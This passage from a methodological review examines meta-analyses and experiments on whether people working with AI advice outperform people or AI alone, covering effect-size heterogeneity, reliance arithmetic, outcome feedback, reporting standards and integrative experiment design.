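In every row, the participants are equally good and fall equally far short of the AI, yet g more than doubles. A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that people use advice worse in long sessions. The weight of each result in the meta-analysis depends on the variation across participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't account for differences in how many cases a score is based on. If an AI gives everyone the same answers, its score doesn't vary across participants, so analysts also have to decide which group's standard deviation to use when calculating g.

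### Which experiments found gains

The 370 effect sizes varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues report an I², the share of variation that sampling error can't explain, of 97.7% for synergy and 93.8% for augmentation. The estimated variance shows how large the differences are, which I² does not. For synergy, the square root of the variance is about 1.09, so if the true effects follow a bell curve, most of them lie between roughly −2.4 and 1.9. The confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07 is for the average effect, so it is a poor guide to what the next experiment will find. Among the decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 effect sizes (44%) were positive.

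To explain the variation, the researchers compared groups of effect sizes. They call the features that define these groups moderators.

| Experiments in which | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone did better than people alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People alone did better than the AI alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Participants chose an option or gave a number | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
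| Participants created something, such as a text | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The AI gave no explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| The AI gave an explanation | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| The AI did not show its confidence | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| The AI showed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |

The largest difference was between experiments in which people alone outperformed the AI and those in which the AI alone outperformed people. Explanations and confidence scores, which researchers have studied most, made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should spend less effort on them and more on the type of task and on how to divide the work between people and AI. Only three experiments had assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In one of these, by Hemmer and co-workers, an AI classified the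 images on which it expected to be more reliable than a person and passed the rest to a person. This arrangement was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

The advice to move away from explanations goes further than the data support. An average across all experiments can hide an effect that appears only under some conditions. In the maze experiments, for example, explanations helped in large mazes but made no difference in small ones. The moderators also overlap. People with the AI beat the AI alone by 1.07 in the creation tasks, compared with 0.22 in the decision tasks, so the AIs in the creation experiments were probably weak relative to the participants. The apparent advantage of creation tasks may partly reflect that weakness. These experiments also all appeared before mid-2023.

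### How the same behaviour can produce synergy or prevent it

Much of the effect of relative ability follows from arithmetic. In the two-stage example with 100 hotel reviews, the participant followed the AI in 70% of the disagreements where it was right and 40% of those where it was wrong, and got three fewer reviews right than the AI. Suppose the same participant works with a different AI. Each alone is right on 60 of 100 reviews, and on 48 reviews only one of them is right. The participant follows correct and incorrect advice at the same rates as before.

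| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 50 | 36 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 24 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 16 |
| Person alone | 60 | 60 |
| AI alone | 80 | 60 |
| Person with the AI | 50 + 21 + 6 = 77 | 36 + 16.8 + 14.4 = 67.2 |
| Difference from the person alone | +17 | +7.2 |
| Difference from the better of the two | −3 | +7.2 |

The person used the advice equally well in both experiments, but a researcher would report that only the second produced synergy, and might look for the cause in the interface or the explanations. The ranking of the two experiments also depends on the measure, because the first has the larger augmentation but only the second has synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where augmentation was 0.74 when the AI alone outperformed people alone and 0.40 when people alone did better.

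A general rule shows when this happens. Let *a* be the number of cases in which only the AI is right and *p* the number in which only the person is right. Let *r* be the rate at which the person follows right advice in these disagreements and *w* the rate at which they follow wrong advice. In a yes-or-no task where the person keeps every answer the AI agrees with, the person with the AI gains *ra* − *wp* answers over the person alone, and gains (1 − *w*)*p* − (1 − *r*)*a* over the AI alone. Both are positive only if

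(1 − *r*) / (1 − *w*) < *p* / *a* < *r* / *w*

When *r* is 70% and *w* is 40%, there is synergy if *p*/*a* is between 0.5 and 1.75. This ratio was 0.33 with the first AI and 1 with the second. Someone who switches at random has the same value for *r* and *w*, so both limits equal 1 and synergy is impossible. Someone who is good at telling right advice from wrong has a wide range of ratios that produce synergy, and can achieve it even with a much stronger or weaker AI.

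Arithmetic doesn't explain everything, though. If the person is right on 80 reviews and the AI on 60, and the person is right in 30 of their disagreements and the AI in 10, the same rates give 75 right answers, fewer than the person would get alone. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues found clear synergy, on average, when people were better than the AI. Perhaps people's lead in those experiments was usually small enough to stay inside the range. The researchers propose another explanation, that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

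An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, described in the meta-analysis, supports this second explanation. It used the same interface and pool of participants for several tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. At rates of 70% and 40%, they would have reached at most 83.5% on the birds (81 + 13.3 − 10.8), even if the AI had been right on all of the 19% they got wrong alone. They must therefore have separated good advice from bad more successfully than those rates imply. But photographs of birds are easier to check than hotel reviews, so the cause may have been the task rather than the participants' general ability.

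### A larger analysis of generative AI

Most of the AIs in the 2024 meta-analysis were models that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. It uses a system the three researchers built, in which AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers, then repeat the process as new papers appear. The results below come from the data release of 26 October 2026, so later figures on the project's website may differ.

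The new analysis is much larger because it includes papers that don't report how the AI performs alone. It has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The average augmentation was 0.53 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 54 of the 451 experiments also measured the AI alone, giving 171 effect sizes for synergy. The average synergy was −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), and −0.20 without eight unusual experiments.

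These averages are close to those in the 2024 analysis, although the two analyses share almost no studies. In the 2024 analysis, synergy seemed to improve over time, from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. The newer averages show no sign that this improvement continued. They also don't show that people use generative AI worse than older systems, because if models become more accurate while people follow right and wrong advice at the same rates, augmentation will tend to rise and synergy to fall.

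The newer analysis also includes outcomes such as speed and creative quality, so it isn't only about advice. A writer who finishes sooner with a chatbot counts toward augmentation as much as a doctor who makes a better diagnosis.

Augmentation was higher in experiments where the AI gave an explanation, a difference not found in the 2024 analysis. But the explanations may only have persuaded people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were, as Bansal and colleagues suspected of earlier studies. Synergy and augmentation were both higher when people and AI did different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features one at a time without adjusting for the number of tests, and treat the differences as suggestions for future experiments.

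Their use of AI agents adds another source of error. When an agent built on a different company's model repeated samples of the work, its decisions matched 90% of the originals for abstracts and 83% for full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers, but that is compatible with errors in up to about a tenth of all the papers. The researchers' own checks also covered only 30 papers at each stage.

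### Outcome feedback and the chance to learn

Most participants in these experiments had little opportunity to learn when the AI was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis for features that could help people learn. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants outcome feedback, and the median number of cases was 30. None of the 10 compared participants who received feedback with others who didn't, and only 3 reported how people's use of the AI changed over the session.

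Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy with and without feedback, using a Bayesian method that averages over many statistical models, including some that allow for publication bias. Each 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the models and the data.

| Experiments with | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
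| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Across all the studies, the estimated difference between feedback and no feedback was 0.34 (interval −0.01 to 0.69), which Berger and colleagues call tentative. The difference was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94) among studies with explanations, but there was no evidence that feedback mattered among those without. The researchers interpret this to mean that people can learn from feedback which explanations signal a reliable answer, but can't learn this from an explanation alone.

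This is plausible and could be why explanations seemed useless in the 2024 analysis. But the estimate of 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero, so the evidence that explanations without feedback are associated with a loss is stronger than the evidence that adding feedback produces a gain. The numbers also need checking, because the table has 172 effect sizes with explanations while the 2024 meta-analysis lists 142, although Berger and colleagues say they took this information from its data.

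A more serious problem is that studies with feedback may differ from the others in many ways, because feedback was not assigned to studies at random. Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one of the four studies that had feedback and conditions with explanations, clearly differs because it matched the accuracy of people and the AI. As the example with two AIs shows, equal accuracy can produce synergy without any learning. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adding each of the earlier moderators in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same. One of these moderators recorded whether people or the AI did better alone, but not by how much.

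In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) assigned feedback at random. In two experiments, with 800 and 711 online participants, people estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first judged 12 couples alone, the first two for practice, then saw an AI's estimate for each couple and revised their answers. Some participants learned the true outcome after each revised answer. Some saw an explanation, which showed the features that mattered most either to the model overall or for that couple.

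Feedback increased the weight of advice in both experiments, by about 0.3 standard deviations. It clearly reduced people's errors only in the first experiment, by about half that amount. Explanations had no reliable effect on either outcome. Feedback and explanations also didn't interact significantly, so the experiments don't support the idea that explanations become useful once people receive feedback. They don't refute it either, because participants received feedback on only 12 couples, and people may not be able to learn much from a bar chart of features.

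Feedback also made people's responses more extreme. The share of answers that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Ahn and colleagues found that participants often moved away from the AI after following it had made their answer about an earlier couple worse. They regard both kinds of response as harmful, but in their own analysis, going somewhat past the AI's estimate still reduced errors on average. This may be because they scored answers by absolute distance from an outcome of 0% or 100%, which favours extreme answers, although they had paid participants by squared error.

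The usefulness of feedback also depends on the task. Berger and colleagues re-analysed three datasets that recorded every decision and found that people learned to follow a better AI only when the cases contained some sign of when it was reliable. In jobs such as lending, people may learn the outcome of a decision late or never. An experiment without feedback may therefore be closer to those working conditions, while one with immediate feedback may show what people can learn under good conditions.

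### Other obstacles to comparison

Researchers often include more of the AI's errors than people would meet in practice, because they need enough wrong advice to measure over-reliance. This changes both the AI's score and the participants' scores. Suppose people reach the right answer in 92% of the cases where the AI is right and in 32% of those where it is wrong. In an experiment where the AI is right 75% of the time, they score 77%, two points above the AI, and appear to achieve synergy. If the AI is right 95% of the time in actual use and people respond the same way, they score 89%, six points below the AI. People may also grow less watchful when errors are rare, which would make the real result worse. If a paper reports results for right and wrong advice separately, readers can recalculate the scores for a different error rate, but they can't correct for a change in watchfulness this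 way.

Many experiments also lack a group needed for comparison. In the generative AI experiments, the missing group is usually the AI alone, although running the model on the same cases would often cost far less than recruiting participants. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a gain of 10 points is close to the best possible or far below what the AI would have achieved on its own. Other experiments have no unaided participants, and almost none include independent judgments that researchers could combine by a rule.

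Studies can use the same name for different measures of reliance. As the two-stage experiments showed, the same decisions can give an over-reliance rate of 10%, 40% or 70%, depending on what researchers divide by. Researchers also handle the weight of advice differently. Ahn and colleagues left out answers that started within 15 percentage points of the AI's estimate. They had planned a limit of 5 points, and checked that the change made no important difference. They kept values below 0 and above 1. Many researchers cut these off, which would have hidden the overshooting that feedback caused.

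The procedures behind the averages also differ. Berger and colleagues found that 236 of the 370 effect sizes came from one-stage procedures and 114 from two-stage ones, while in a few others people asked for advice or waited for it. For 141 effect sizes, the papers didn't report whether participants had any incentive to perform well. Many experiments also don't fully specify the decision problem, so a low score may reflect poor judgment in one study and a lack of information in another.

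Publication bias is harder to detect. If journals prefer positive results, small experiments will be published mainly when they find large effects by luck. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, the pattern publication bias would produce. For synergy, the 2024 analysis found no such pattern, and the test in the newer analysis was not significant. Small experiments may also differ for other reasons, such as recruiting specialists or using tasks on which the AI helps more. The true average augmentation may be somewhat below the published figures, but neither analysis establishes by how much.

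Most of these problems would be smaller if researchers shared their data. Vaccaro and colleagues had to ask authors for missing numbers, and when they got no answer, they sometimes used software to read values off published graphs. Without a record of individual decisions, nobody can recalculate a study's reliance rates using another definition or check whether participants improved during the session.

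### Reporting, shared data and replication

Vaccaro and colleagues propose standards for future experiments. Researchers would agree on benchmark tasks and the level of quality that people and AI must reach, describe payments and procedures in a common vocabulary, and report how well people and AI perform separately and together. A public repository would hold the data, code and records of each interaction. Berger and colleagues also ask for data on individual participants and decisions, and for reviews that include work from before 2018 and from human factors and the psychology of judgment.

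Even a small reporting template would help. For a yes-or-no task in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice, it could include the four counts from the example with two AIs, and how often people followed right and wrong advice that differed from their first answer. Readers could then calculate most of the common measures and estimate what the same behaviour would produce with a more accurate AI. The estimate could be wrong, because people may follow a better AI more often, but other researchers could test it. One-stage experiments can't supply these counts, but researchers could still report each group's results on every case.

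Records of individual decisions are more useful than any template, since researchers don't have to agree on the best measure to use them. In a meta-analysis, researchers can also work from decisions instead of averages, and study how people's use of advice changes between the first case and the hundredth. The main obstacle to sharing these records is privacy, since medical and court records can identify people, and participants may have revealed personal details in conversations with a chatbot. In those cases, researchers could at least share whether each answer was right and what the AI advised.

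Shared tasks would remove some accidental differences between studies. But if the field settles on five benchmark tasks, designers may learn a lot about what helps people with those tasks and little about what helps with others, which is already a risk with recidivism prediction.

Replication tests whether a result holds when the participants or presentation change. Ahn and colleagues ran their experiment twice, with different recruitment sites and interfaces. The first run alone would have given readers good reason to believe that feedback improves decisions on this task. But replication with the same task can't show whether feedback would help on a different one, such as assessing X-rays.

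### Testing many designs in one study

In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue that reforming individual studies will not be enough. Researchers usually run one experiment to test a theory, assume that the result holds more widely, and leave it to later publications to fit the findings together. They say this last step is inefficient at best and may not happen at all. When two experiments differ in a dozen ways, nobody can say why their results differ, even if both experiments are sound. Abdullah Almaatouq also co-authored both meta-analyses and the feedback experiment.

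Their alternative is integrative experiment design. Researchers first list the ways experiments on a question could differ, which together form a design space. They then choose many points in that space, run an experiment at each, and fit a model that predicts the results at points they haven't tried. They test those predictions with new experiments and revise the model.

For AI advice, the dimensions could include the accuracy of the AI, the overlap between its errors and people's, the timing of the advice, explanations, feedback, pay and expertise. Three settings for each of these seven would give 2,187 combinations. Testing each one with 100 participants, about as many as Bansal and colleagues had in each condition, would require more than 200,000 people. Researchers would have to sample the combinations and use the model to predict the results for the rest. In part of the existing literature,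 feedback goes together with equal accuracy between the AI and the participants. Researchers who choose the combinations themselves could separate the two and find out whether feedback helps when the AI is much stronger than the participants, which no re-analysis of published averages can reliably show.

Evidence from other fields suggests that an experiment's result can depend as much on its design as on the question it tests. *Competition and moral behavior* reports a project in which 45 experimental designs tested whether competition makes people behave less morally. The average effect was small, about 0.1 standard deviations, and the results differed substantially between designs. An earlier project by Landy and co-workers found even larger differences, with an average standard deviation between designs of about 0.4. An effect of 0.2 is considered small, so variation of 0.4 is easily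 enough to change the sign of a result. It is unknown whether results on AI advice vary less or more than this, because nobody has yet had many teams design experiments on the same question about it.

The proposal appeared with commentaries, several of them critical. One objection is that researchers need to know which features matter before they can list them. If they fix the dimensions too early, they may measure a poor set very thoroughly and stop inventing new kinds of experiment. This is a danger for research on AI advice, because a design space drawn up in 2020 would probably have included the format of explanations but not a conversation in which the user has to describe the problem. Other critics regard conflicting results as a normal stage of experimental science, which researchers get past by gradually improving their methods and identifying what interferes with the result.

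In *Representative design*, Holleman proposes instead that researchers sample situations from the environment they want to learn about, rather than construct combinations of features. A study of lending might use several hundred consecutive applications from a bank, along with the advice that the bank's model gave. The AI's errors would then be as rare and as hard to spot as they are in the bank's own work. But features that occur together in the bank would also occur together in the study, so it would be hard to tell which of them caused people to follow bad advice. A representative study is better suited to predicting what will happen in that bank, while an integrative study is better suited to explaining why banks and hospitals differ.

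Researchers have begun to use integrative designs to study other subjects, such as the effect of punishment on cooperation in groups. The nearest example for AI advice is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which gives each participant ten decision tasks chosen at random from a set of 30 used in earlier work in behavioural economics. Because the researchers took the tasks from an existing collection, they could not pick only those on which they expected the AI to have an effect. Most teams that recruit online could sample tasks in this way, which covers one dimension of the design space. Sampling over expertise is much harder, since a study would need radiologists, loan officers and judges who could all attempt comparable tasks.
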